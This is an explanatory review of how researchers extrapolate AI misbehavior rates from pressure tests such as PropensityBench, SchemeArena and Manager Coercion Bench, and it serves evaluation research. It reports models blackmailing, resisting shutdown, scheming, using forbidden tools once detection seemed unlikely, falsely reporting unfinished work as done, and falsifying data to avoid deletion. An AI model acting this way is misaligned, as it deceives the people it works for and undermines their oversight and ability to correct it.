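# Estimating ordinary rates of AI misbehavior from high-pressure tests

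## Why test models under pressure if the question is how they behave without it?

Language models are AI systems that produce text. Many now work as agents, with software that lets them read mail, run code or move files for a person. Before such a model is released, developers and outside evaluators check it for misbehavior, meaning actions that break its instructions or that the people it works for would not accept. For example, the model might hide a message its user needed, spend money without approval, or report unfinished work as finished.

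Much of the published evidence comes from tests that put the model under pressure. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), lists earlier experiments in which models resisted modification during training, interfered with their own shutdown, and resorted to blackmail under threat of replacement. Such situations are rare in everyday use, and a company deciding on a release wants to know how often the model will misbehave while it books trips and fixes spreadsheets. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain-language account of the same study, repeats a common criticism that researchers found the worrying behavior by searching for it, so its prevalence "in the wild" remains unclear.

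Researchers want to know how often models misbehave in the mild situations that make up most real use, but misbehavior there is too rare to count directly. They therefore measure it under pressure, where it is frequent, and extrapolate to ordinary conditions.

### Why ordinary runs yield so few cases

The misbehavior rate is the share of independent runs, under stated conditions, in which the model takes the action that the testers have defined as misbehavior. Call the true rate p. Each run stays clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how large p could be before such a record becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%:

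(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n runs produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming series of endoscopic operations without a single death. The paper gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

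A model that gets through a thousand test runs without misbehaving could still have a misbehavior rate of 0.3%. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, and a single bad run among them raises it to about 1.6 in a million. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so clean runs on travel bookings don't limit how high the rate could be on payroll tasks.

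Measuring a rare behavior's rate takes more runs than putting an upper limit on it, because a behavior with probability p appears only about once every 1/p runs. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses per prompt so that a behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 500 times, enough to estimate its rate with a standard error of about 5% of that rate. They could draw that many because they used a very small model and stopped each answer after 50 tokens (word fragments). Nobody can do the same with a large model that works through a long office task in every run.

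Some kinds of misbehavior are rare in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied automated graders to about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Per 100,000 of the model's turns, the graders flagged about 322 that presented something as true although the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise, and 3.7 that gave unsafe help with self-harm. At those rates, a test of 1,000 turns would show about three such fabrications on average, and 96 times out of 100 it would show no unsafe self-harm answer.

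Even that sample can miss rare misbehavior. Williams and colleagues put the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003% of traffic. This is several times higher than the 0.0004% that the rule of three gives for 700,000 clean observations, because they assumed they would need to see a behavior ten times before they could count on noticing it, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds at once.

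Rates this low still matter because deployed models handle so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a behavior that occurs once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times daily. Even a few cases can be serious. Xun and colleagues point to agents that tried to hack government websites while working on ordinary data retrieval tasks.

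### Pressure and its three forms

Pressure here means any feature of a test that gives the model more reason to misbehave. It takes three forms.

Goal conflict is a difference between the goal the model was given and what the people around it now want. For example, an AI office assistant has a standing instruction to keep travel costs down, and then an employee asks it to book a business-class seat.

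Threat means the model faces replacement, restriction or something similar. In one setting that Järviniemi and colleagues built, an assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and finds one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

Option scarcity means that acceptable ways to finish the task are absent or fail. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives the example of a travel-planning agent that must follow a rule against air travel, with a customer who urgently needs to get somewhere and can only arrive in time by flying. The agent should explain why the task is impossible, and the experiment counts how often it breaks the rule instead.

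Pressure of this kind makes misbehavior frequent enough to study. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases in their first test versions, which left them nothing to compare. For *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that most versions of the task forbid, such as moving credits from another team without approval from finance. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the testers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. That effect was clear across the ten models, even though each model had only 21 baseline runs across all seven tasks. With so few runs, a model that never took the shortcut in them could still have a true baseline rate of 13%.

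Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, shows evaluators where and how the model fails. But because evaluators choose those inputs for producing failures, the share of failures among them doesn't estimate the probability of failure in use, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Direct testing on representative inputs does estimate that probability, but it misses the rare cases.

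### Propensity, odds and the odds ratio

These tests aim to measure a model's propensity, meaning its tendency to take an action it is able to take. A model may have the capability to disable a cost control and almost never do it. The term "propensity" doesn't imply blame, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on work about traits as harmless as introversion.

A propensity also has a value only under particular conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it relative to the conditions of deployment and warns that evaluations based on old data become outdated when those conditions change. A statement such as "this model misbehaves 2% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the situations.

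Researchers often use odds to compare two conditions. If the misbehavior rate is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). A rate of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one bad run for every four good ones. The odds ratio is the odds of misbehavior under one condition divided by the odds under the other.

| Change in rate | Odds before | Odds after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0.0101 | 0.0526 | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.2 |
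| 1% to 2% | 0.0101 | 0.0204 | 2.0 |
| 33% to 50% | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 96% to 98% | 24 | 49 | 2.0 |

An increase from 1% to 5% and an increase from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes misbehavior five times as common and the second only 1.08 times as common. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because they reflect this difference: they are 5.2 and 1.2 respectively. Odds are also convenient for extrapolation because they can double from any starting point, whereas a rate above 50% can't double without exceeding 100%.

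Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of rates. UK AISI explains an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold rise in the rate of misbehavior. This approximation is close when misbehavior is rare, since a rate of 2% rises to about 3%. But a rate of 50% rises only to 60%, which is a 1.2-fold rise.

### The rate at one mild condition and the overall rate in use

"The ordinary rate" may mean two things. One is the rate under a single mild condition, such as a routine booking with no conflict, no threat and several acceptable options. The other is the overall rate in use, which also covers the pressure that arises in real work when bookings fail, managers change their minds, or somebody discusses replacing the assistant in a thread it reads.

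The overall rate depends on the exposure mix, the shares of real use that fall at each level of pressure. It is a weighted sum:

overall rate = sum over conditions of (share of use) × (rate there)

Suppose 0.1% of sessions are high-pressure, and the model misbehaves in 20% of those and in 0.001% of the rest. Out of a million sessions, 1,000 are high-pressure and produce 200 cases of misbehavior. The other 999,000 produce about 10. The overall rate is about 210 in a million, or 0.021%, and about 95% of the cases come from the high-pressure sessions.

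In this example, the high-pressure rate counts directly toward the overall rate, without extrapolation. Even if the mild rate were ten times higher than assumed, the overall rate would rise only from 0.021% to 0.030%. An error in the share of sessions that are high-pressure would matter far more. If that share were 1% instead of 0.1%, the overall rate would be about 0.2%.

Mild sessions can instead account for most of the misbehavior. With these two rates, the two groups contribute equally when about 1 session in 20,000 is high-pressure. If the true share is one in a million, high-pressure sessions supply only about 2% of the cases, and the total depends almost entirely on the mild rate, which nobody can measure directly. So whether an evaluator needs to extrapolate depends partly on how often users' sessions are high-pressure, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model.

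Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of drawing out the bad behavior and similarly find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If a deployment contains n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). In the example above, 10,000 randomly drawn sessions have an 88% chance of including at least one case.

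This works only if the high-pressure rate comes from situations like those real users produce. In the sum, a 20% rate from a contrived scenario should be multiplied only by the share of sessions that resemble the scenario, and that share may be close to zero.

### What an extrapolation has to assume

Where the rate under mild conditions does matter, the evaluator has to infer a low rate of misbehavior from a high one, and no fixed conversion factor works. The figures from Williams and colleagues illustrate this, although they concern prompts that OpenAI selected because they had caused trouble before, which is a looser kind of stress than pressure as defined here. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time, about 1,200 times its rate in real traffic. For sexual content, the factor was about 60. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the selected prompts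 produced no failures, while the graders found 11.4 per 100,000 turns in real use.

Extrapolating from high-pressure tests to ordinary use requires assuming that we know how the rate of misbehavior changes with pressure, and that misbehavior has the same cause at low and high pressure.

The response curve gives the misbehavior rate at each level of pressure. On a scale from 0 (ordinary) to 4, for example, tests might measure rates of 20% at level 4 and 5% at level 3. If each step down divides the odds by the same factor, here 4.75, the rate at level 0 is about 0.05%. If each step instead subtracts 15 percentage points, the rate reaches zero before level 2. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly, so choosing between them requires measurements at lower pressure levels or knowledge from other sources.

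The assumption about causes is harder to check, because the same act can have different causes. As UK AISI notes, a model might delete an important message because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, and not because it is working against its users. Suppose a model under threat deletes messages in 20% of runs, while in ordinary sessions it deletes one in 50,000 because it mistakes them for spam. Lowering the threat step by step would show the threat-driven deletions falling towards zero but never reveal the spam errors, so the extrapolated rate would be too low.

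The estimate can also be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues describe two readings of a test in which a model resists shutdown. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation. Or it may have a general weakness that lets a purpose-built scenario push it into any behavior, which the testers exploited to bring out resistance. In the second case, the measured rate reflects the setup, and there may be no corresponding rate in ordinary use. Their own results include a milder example, a scenario about buying computer chips in which failing to send an email the user had asked for counted as misbehavior. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost never did this without a goal conflict but did it much more often with one. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. A forecast for everyday office work based on that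 rate would therefore partly reflect how often the models ask questions.

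## What happens when pressure is raised step by step?

To draw a response curve, researchers need misbehavior rates for the same model on the same tasks at several levels of pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured such rates for 12 language models from 2024 and 2025. The test gives a model a task, makes the permitted method fail, and then sends up to 12 messages that give the model more and more reason to use a forbidden one.

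### How PropensityBench works

The benchmark contains 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves, gathering resources or resisting removal). In each scenario, the model plays an employee with a task and a set of simulated tools. Most look up information, and only two can complete the task. The safe tool needs details that the model must first look up, while the forbidden tool needs no input. The researchers tell the model that both tools achieve the same result, prohibit it from using the forbidden one, and describe the serious harm that would follow if it did.

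The forbidden tool works, but every correct call to the safe tool returns an error. To keep the model from spending its turns on debugging, the researchers tell it that the fault is in the backend software. The model can declare that it is giving up on the task, but the run then continues with the next pressure message.

The messages come in six kinds: deadlines, financial losses, shortages of computing resources, threats to the model's own position, offers of influence, and weakening oversight. Sehwag and colleagues label the oversight messages "evaluation awareness", although they concern how closely people supervise the model, not whether it is in a test. Each run uses one kind, which makes 979 × 6 = 5,874 tasks. The kinds overlap somewhat because every message also mentions an approaching deadline.

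A run starts at level 0, where the model has only the task instruction. Levels 1 to 12 each add one message, and the model can still read everything from earlier levels. The model gets up to 12 turns per level, so a run can last 156 turns. The run ends when the model calls the forbidden tool or after level 12. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it called the forbidden tool at any level, averaged over the four subject areas.

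Confusion about the rules explains little of the result. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of cases on average.

### One run in detail

Sehwag and colleagues published a shortened version of a run in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash plays a cryptography specialist who has to complete a security audit. At level 0, the model looks up what it needs and calls the safe tool, which returns an error. Several more attempts fail the same way.

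The model then begins to receive messages. In an early one, a senior security analyst says the deadline is about seven weeks away and puts the chance of an unauthorized action being detected at 60%. In a later one, a regional security manager allows 96 hours and puts the chance of detection at about 9%. The model cites both new figures in its written reasoning and notes that the long-term consequences of the forbidden tool are severe. It then calls the tool anyway, and the run ends.

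If the model had kept using the safe tool, the messages would have continued up to level 12. The researchers fixed the content of the messages in advance by rating each ingredient of the pressure, such as the time left or the chance of detection, from 1 to 9, and by setting the sender's rank. By level 12 of this kind of run, the sender would be a board member or founder, less than an hour would be left, and the chance of detection would be down to 0.01%.

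The pressure levels are in order, but nobody has measured the distances between them. In three pairs of messages (7 and 8, 9 and 10, 11 and 12), the two messages have identical intensity settings and differ only in the sender's rank. Level 12 therefore can't be assumed to be twice as much pressure as level 6, and anyone who fits a curve to the level numbers has to assume a spacing.

### How fast the models reached their top scores

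For each level, Sehwag and colleagues report what share of a model's misbehaving runs had ended by then. Multiplying this share by the model's top score gives the approximate percentage of all runs in which it had used the forbidden tool by that level:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 58% | 69% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
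| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 31% | 51% | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 16% | 22% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost reached its final rate by level 4, and the eight strongest messages added only about two percentage points. GPT-4o had reached less than half of its final rate by then, and its rate kept rising to the end.

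Four of these five models misbehaved in about 4% of runs at level 0, and in 12%, 23%, 46% and 78% of runs at the last level. So a low rate without pressure messages is a poor predictor of the rate with them.

### Does the top score predict the zero-pressure score?

Estimating ordinary rates means extrapolating from high pressure to low, the reverse of raising pressure step by step. Sehwag and colleagues report scores at both low and high pressure for all 12 models. The odds ratios below are calculated from those scores.

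| Model | Zero pressure | Maximum pressure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 2.2 |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 3.7 |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 6.4 |
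| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 91 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same score under maximum pressure, but their zero-pressure scores differ by a factor of ten. Across the 12 models, the odds ratio between the two scores ranges from 2.2 to 91, so no single multiplier converts one into the other. Random variation can't explain this spread, because the researchers ran the evaluation three times and the standard deviations for both scores were at most 1.3 percentage points.

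An evaluator who knows both scores for eleven of the models, but only the maximum-pressure score for the twelfth, could forecast that model's zero-pressure rate with a common multiplier by dividing its maximum-pressure odds by the median odds ratio of the other eleven. When this is repeated for each model in turn, eight of the 12 forecasts fall within a factor of two of the measured rate, which is better than the range of odds ratios might suggest. But the forecast for GPT-4o is 19% against a measured 4.7%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it is 48.5% against 3.7%. For o4-mini the forecast is dangerously low, at 3.5% against a measured 7.8%. The evaluator could not have determined from the maximum-pressure scores which forecasts to distrust.

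The maximum-pressure scores are more useful for ranking models. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if the models were in the same order in both, is about 0.64, or about 0.87 without Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluator could reasonably expect a model that scores 10% under maximum pressure to have a lower zero-pressure rate than one that scores 70%, though an occasional model will rank very differently at zero pressure.

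Scale AI, which co-developed the benchmark, overstates the contrast between scores with and without pressure. Its results page, *PropensityBench* (2025), compares the average of 46.9% under pressure with a near-zero baseline for most of the safety-trained models. But the average score without pressure was 18.6%, and only five of the 12 models scored below 5%.

### Stronger pressure or more chances?

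The zero-pressure score covers one level, and the maximum-pressure score covers 13, so a model can score higher at maximum pressure just because it had more chances to call the forbidden tool.

GPT-4o shows how much this could matter. It used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of runs at zero pressure. If it had gone through 13 independent levels with that same 4.7% chance at each, and the messages had no effect at all, the share of runs with at least one forbidden call would be

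1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 46.5%

Its actual score was 46.1%. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash from repetition alone, but the model scored 77.8%, so the messages must have raised its rate. The other ten models all scored lower than repetition alone would predict. For example, o3 scored 10.5% rather than 25%.

Pressure may still have affected those models. The calculation treats the levels as independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Some scenarios lead to forbidden calls more often than others, and a model that used the safe tool at level 0 of a scenario will probably use it again if nothing changes. Thirteen levels without pressure would then produce fewer forbidden calls than the formula gives. The maximum-pressure score can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of repetition, but a control that runs the same 13 levels with neutral messages could. The scenario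 files already include messages written to exert no pressure.

The level-by-level results help a little, because they let us calculate the share of runs still going at each level that ended in a forbidden call there. For GPT-4o, this share is about 4% at level 0, 11% at level 1 and 2% at levels 2 and 3. From level 4 to level 12 it stays between 3% and 6%. Sehwag and colleagues read the slow climb in GPT-4o's cumulative failure rate as a sign that it withstands more pressure before it fails. But a constant chance of about 4.6% per level from level 4 onward would produce the same climb, even though the messages become much more severe over those levels.

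For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate among remaining runs falls from 37% at level 0 to 34%, 26%, 16% and 10% at the next four levels, and to about 2% at level 6. The scenarios in which the model was most likely to use the forbidden tool had already ended, so the fall probably doesn't mean that stronger messages made it safer. Its earlier refusals, which it could still read, may also have made further refusals more likely.

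Some evidence suggests that the content of the messages matters too. From message 7 onward, each message raises either the intensity or the sender's rank, but not both. Messages 10 and 12 raise only the rank and account for 1.3% and 1.4% of misbehaving runs, on average across the models. Message 11 raises only the intensity and accounts for 2.2%. Repetition alone would not explain the increase at message 11. The first message also had a large effect on some models. Among runs still going, Gemini 2.0 Flash's misbehavior rate rose from about 4% at level 0 to 28% at level 1.

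Engineers meet a similar difficulty in step-stress testing, where the same unit goes through rising levels of stress and carries the wear from one level into the next. With language models, researchers could easily avoid this by starting separate runs from a fresh copy at each level, with the same number of turns and only one pressure message per run. The rate at level 8 would then include nothing carried over from earlier levels.

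### The zero-pressure score includes pressure

The safe tool also fails at level 0. In the published run, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives several errors before the first pressure message. For every model, the zero-pressure score is within about 1.2 percentage points of the level 0 rate, which suggests that the zero-pressure scores come from the first stage of the same runs.

The baseline therefore already involves option scarcity, because the model has a job to finish, the permitted method keeps failing, and the model has information that an available but forbidden method will work. In most ordinary work, the safe tool would complete the task on the first or second call. In the workplace tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, blocking the official procedure was enough to raise the misbehavior rate. The failing tool may also account for some of the 2.2% for o3 and the 57.8% for Qwen 3 8B. Measuring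 how much would require running the scenarios with a safe tool that works.

The rate in the main results is also lower because the forbidden tool has a name that signals danger. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the test with harmless-sounding names but kept the tool's function and the warnings about its consequences the same. Under maximum pressure, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and the average over all models rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

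Giving the tools harmless names made a large difference even before the first pressure message. The level 0 rate, again calculated by multiplying the shares and scores, rises from about 2% to 17% for o3, from 4% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 7% to 33% for o4-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which responded most to the pressure messages, hardly responded to the names, rising from about 4% to 6%. Developers of ordinary software rarely give a risky function a name that makes the risk obvious, so the harmless names are closer to everyday conditions in this respect.

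The zero-pressure score could therefore overestimate the ordinary rate of misbehavior because the safe tool fails, or underestimate it because the forbidden tool's name acts as a warning. The score also comes from scenarios about topics few users raise, such as pathogens and self-copying software. Even an extrapolation that predicted it perfectly would not by itself establish the rate in ordinary use.

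### Newer models under economic pressure

Scale AI's results page, last updated in November 2025, lists the same 12 models. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its main experiment compares two levels of pressure instead of 13.

In each round, the model reads about an event that went viral, chooses one of several memes, and posts it to a community on a simulated Reddit. Popular posts earn points called karma. Some memes count as harmful, for example because they use slurs, mock a disability, or present a made-up claim about a public figure as fact. According to the prompt, offensive memes have a 30% chance of being removed, which reduces the model's karma.

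Under normal conditions, the model has to increase its karma from 15,000 to 25,000 and is shown that it is doing well. Under desperate conditions, its balance has dropped below the starting point, the target is 50,000, and the prompt states that cautious play caused its losses. If the balance falls below 10,000, the model is removed from the simulation.

All ten models chose harmful memes more often under desperate conditions. The average increase was 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 30% to 44%. Odds ratios calculated from the published rates run from 1.4 to 3.0, a much narrower range than in PropensityBench.

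Part of the reason may be that the two studies count differently. Sakib and colleagues report the share of individual choices that were harmful, so a longer run doesn't automatically produce a higher rate. They also found that models under desperate conditions chose harmful memes at a raised rate from the start, with no clear trend over later rounds. This makes the comparison between conditions cleaner than the one between level 0 and level 12. The narrow range could also be a feature of this one task, and the individual estimates are uncertain, with an interval of 8 to 35 percentage points for GPT-5.1's increase. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the model's published rates of 39.13% and 60.87% correspond to 9 and 14 cases out of 23, and neither rate matches a whole number of cases out of the 98 events the researchers report using.

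The normal condition is no closer to ordinary use than PropensityBench's baseline. In the normal condition, models chose a harmful meme in 26% to 79% of rounds, because every round offered one and the task was to collect upvotes. The definition of harm is also broad. When Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of the choices counted as harmful by hand, they judged 152 truly harmful and 228 merely edgy.

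They also built up the desperate condition piece by piece with three of the models, which comes closer to a graded test. Raising the karma target alone increased harmful choices by 9.3 percentage points over normal conditions. With the elimination rule added, the increase was 29.3 points. Adding the history of losses brought it down to 14.4, and adding the blame raised it to 17.6. Each step made the prompt more stressful, at least to a human reader, but the misbehavior rate did not rise at every step.

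In another experiment on the same three models, the researchers varied the elements separately over 1,089 decisions. The elimination rule raised harmful choices by 9.2 points even in calm language. Without that rule, a higher target, threatening language or an instruction to maximize karma had no clear effect. Both experiments suggest that the elimination rule is the element that matters, but full pressure added 17.6 points in the first and only 10.1 points over the mildest condition in the second. Researchers therefore can't build a pressure scale for a response curve by counting the stressful elements in a prompt.

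## Which kinds of pressure matter, and do their effects carry over between settings?

Several other studies change one condition at a time and keep the rest of the scenario the same. If the resulting odds ratios were similar in every setting, an evaluator could use them to remove the effect of pressure from a test result.

### Goal conflict and threat, separately and together

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic. They varied whether a company's aims conflicted with its AI assistant's goal and whether the company planned to replace the assistant, and they included a control with neither. Järviniemi and colleagues later based three of their scenarios on that study. They say their results were similar, with more misbehavior when a conflict or a threat was present.

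Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested all four combinations across 400 scenarios, using older models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each scenario gives an AI agent a short task it can finish honestly. The goal condition adds a long-term aim that conflicts with the task. For example, an agent auditing a bank's security also aims to make itself hard to remove. The threat condition adds a consequence for failure, such as the end of the agent's contract. Ruan and colleagues counted how often the agent schemed, meaning it covertly pursued a misaligned goal.

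| Condition | Scheming rate across models |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22% to 32% |
| Threat only | 2 to 8 percentage points higher than with neither |
| Conflicting goal only | 74% to 81% |
| Both | little higher than with the goal only |

The published ranges imply an odds ratio between about 6 and 16 for the goal, depending on which baseline belongs to which model, and between about 1.1 and 1.6 for the threat.

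The threat may have had even less effect on the agents' actions. A run could count as scheming because of the model's written reasoning alone, and the threat-only condition had the largest share of runs with such reasoning but no matching action. The estimated effect of the goal is probably also too high, because the researchers kept a scenario for the benchmark only if at least one model schemed in it with a long-term goal and a hint in the prompt. Scenarios chosen that way will tend to produce less scheming when the goal is removed.

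The baseline of 22% to 32% is also doubtful, because an AI judge assigned the labels. On a sample that people had also labeled, the judge's accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that people also considered scheming) were both 83.03%, and it caught 100% of the scheming runs. This combination is possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people considered clean. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize a clean run, and an unknown part of the baseline could be false alarms. Ruan and colleagues warn against reading any of their rates as estimates of how common scheming is in deployment.

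### Twelve factors set at random

Järviniemi and colleagues covered more models and many more conditions. They built 11 environments, each allowing one specific kind of misbehavior, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. In each run, they set 12 factors independently at random, except for a few that didn't fit a particular environment.

Six of the factors, which they call strategic, affect how much the model could gain from misbehaving:

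- whether the prompt gives the model an explicit goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want
- whether the model faces replacement or a milder threat
- whether somebody will review its actions
- whether the misbehavior would achieve its intended effect
- whether the model's reasoning is private

The other six are instructions against misaligned behavior, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label around the model's written reasoning.

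Because of the random settings, runs with a goal conflict contain roughly the same mix of threats, instructions and dates as runs without one. A difference in misbehavior between the two groups is therefore due to the conflict, apart from chance. To measure all 12 effects at once, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

ln(odds of misbehavior) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

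F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors in a run. c₁(F₁) is how much the first factor's setting adds to the log odds, and the other c terms do the same for the other factors. The intercept b covers everything else about the model and the scenario. When the researchers pooled several models and environments, they used one shared set of c terms but gave each model-environment pair its own b.

Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so each factor multiplies the odds. If b is −3 and the other terms add up to zero, the odds are e⁻³, or about 0.05, which is a rate of 4.7%. A goal conflict that adds 0.405 multiplies the odds by e⁰·⁴⁰⁵, or 1.5, and raises the rate to about 7%.

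The equation assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this only briefly. They checked whether the action's chance of working mattered more when a goal was present, when oversight was absent or when particular reasoning instructions were given, and found nothing significant. They also repeated some configurations 30 times to learn how predictable the behavior could be at best. In the few cases they checked, a larger regression with extra factors specific to each environment captured on average about half of what was predictable. The regression with only the 12 factors often captured much less.

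### Why the study reports relative effects

Misbehavior occurred in 132,669 runs (21%), but this rate mostly reflects the researchers' choices. They had already adjusted the environments to bring out misbehavior, and they included a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a replacement threat in 50% because they expected more misbehavior under those conditions. A different mix of conditions would have given a different rate, and the researchers point out that no mix is the natural one.

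They also argue that changes in a rate reveal more about its cause than the rate itself does. Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than an older one. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may just interfere less with any procedure people set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. To tell them apart, a tester can compare runs in which interference would save the model with runs in which it wouldn't.

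That is a good reason to report odds ratios in a study of causes. An evaluator estimating the ordinary rate also needs b for ordinary work, which none of the study's environments represents.

### Which factors had consistent effects

Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 model-environment pairs. Where goal instructions or goal conflict clearly affected misbehavior, they increased it in 92% of cases. The average effect was modest, with odds ratios of about 1.5 according to UK AISI.

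The 92% describes only the direction of the effects, and their size varied a great deal. In the chip-buying scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 59% of its runs. About three quarters of all its runs there would have included a goal conflict, and it almost never misbehaved without one, so its rate with a conflict must have been close to 79%. When the researchers removed this scenario and three others in which the misbehavior was open to dispute, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

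Threats had less consistent effects than goals. The effects of human review and of the action's chance of working were even less consistent, and the chance of working had only a small effect on average. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the misbehavior and that models respond more to whatever stands out in the story. But they often described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while the cues about whether an action would work were subtler. In one environment, the cue was a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the recipient later that day anyway.

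Explicit instructions mattered about as much as goals. Telling a model not to do things people would disapprove of, or to check with people when unsure, had some of the largest effects in the study. Together, the six non-strategic factors explained about as much of the behavior as the six strategic ones. An office assistant's ordinary misbehavior rate therefore depends on both how the company words its instructions and how much pressure the work involves.

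Some effects changed direction between developers. When the environment contained more irrelevant material, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. An average across developers would therefore be a poor guide to how any one developer's models behave.

### Removing acceptable options

The 12 factors do not include option scarcity. Manager Coercion Bench, a 2026 benchmark of how AI models treat other AI models, tests one form of it by removing an easy way to report failure.

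The tested model has to deliver a small piece of office work that only another AI agent, called Atlas, can produce. Atlas politely refuses. The tested model can ask again with more pressure, report the task as done, or report that it failed. In one variant, the researchers removed the option to report failure. They ran 30 conversations per condition with each of six models.

Without that option, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 each falsely claimed that the work was finished in at least 20 of 30 conversations. With it, Gemini did so once and Grok never did. Removing the option multiplied Gemini's odds of a false report by at least 58. The other four models made no false reports in either condition, but with 30 conversations each, their true rates could still be as high as about 10%.

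The option to report failure had much less effect on how the models treated Atlas. Even with this option, four of the six models threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. One change to the scenario can therefore nearly eliminate one kind of misbehavior while barely changing another.

The effect of a threat also depended on the model. The false reports came from conversations in which the tested model would lose its place on the client's account if it failed. When the researchers removed this consequence but still gave the models no way to report failure, Gemini's false reports fell to 5 of 30, about a tenfold drop in the odds, while Grok's stayed about the same.

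In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues changed the tools available to a model. Their scenarios let agents preserve themselves or gain resources by deceiving their users, but the agents could also complete the work honestly. Even with the strongest incentives, they found almost no scheming. The one exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which falsified budget data in 3 of 100 runs after identifying its own deletion as the cheapest option.

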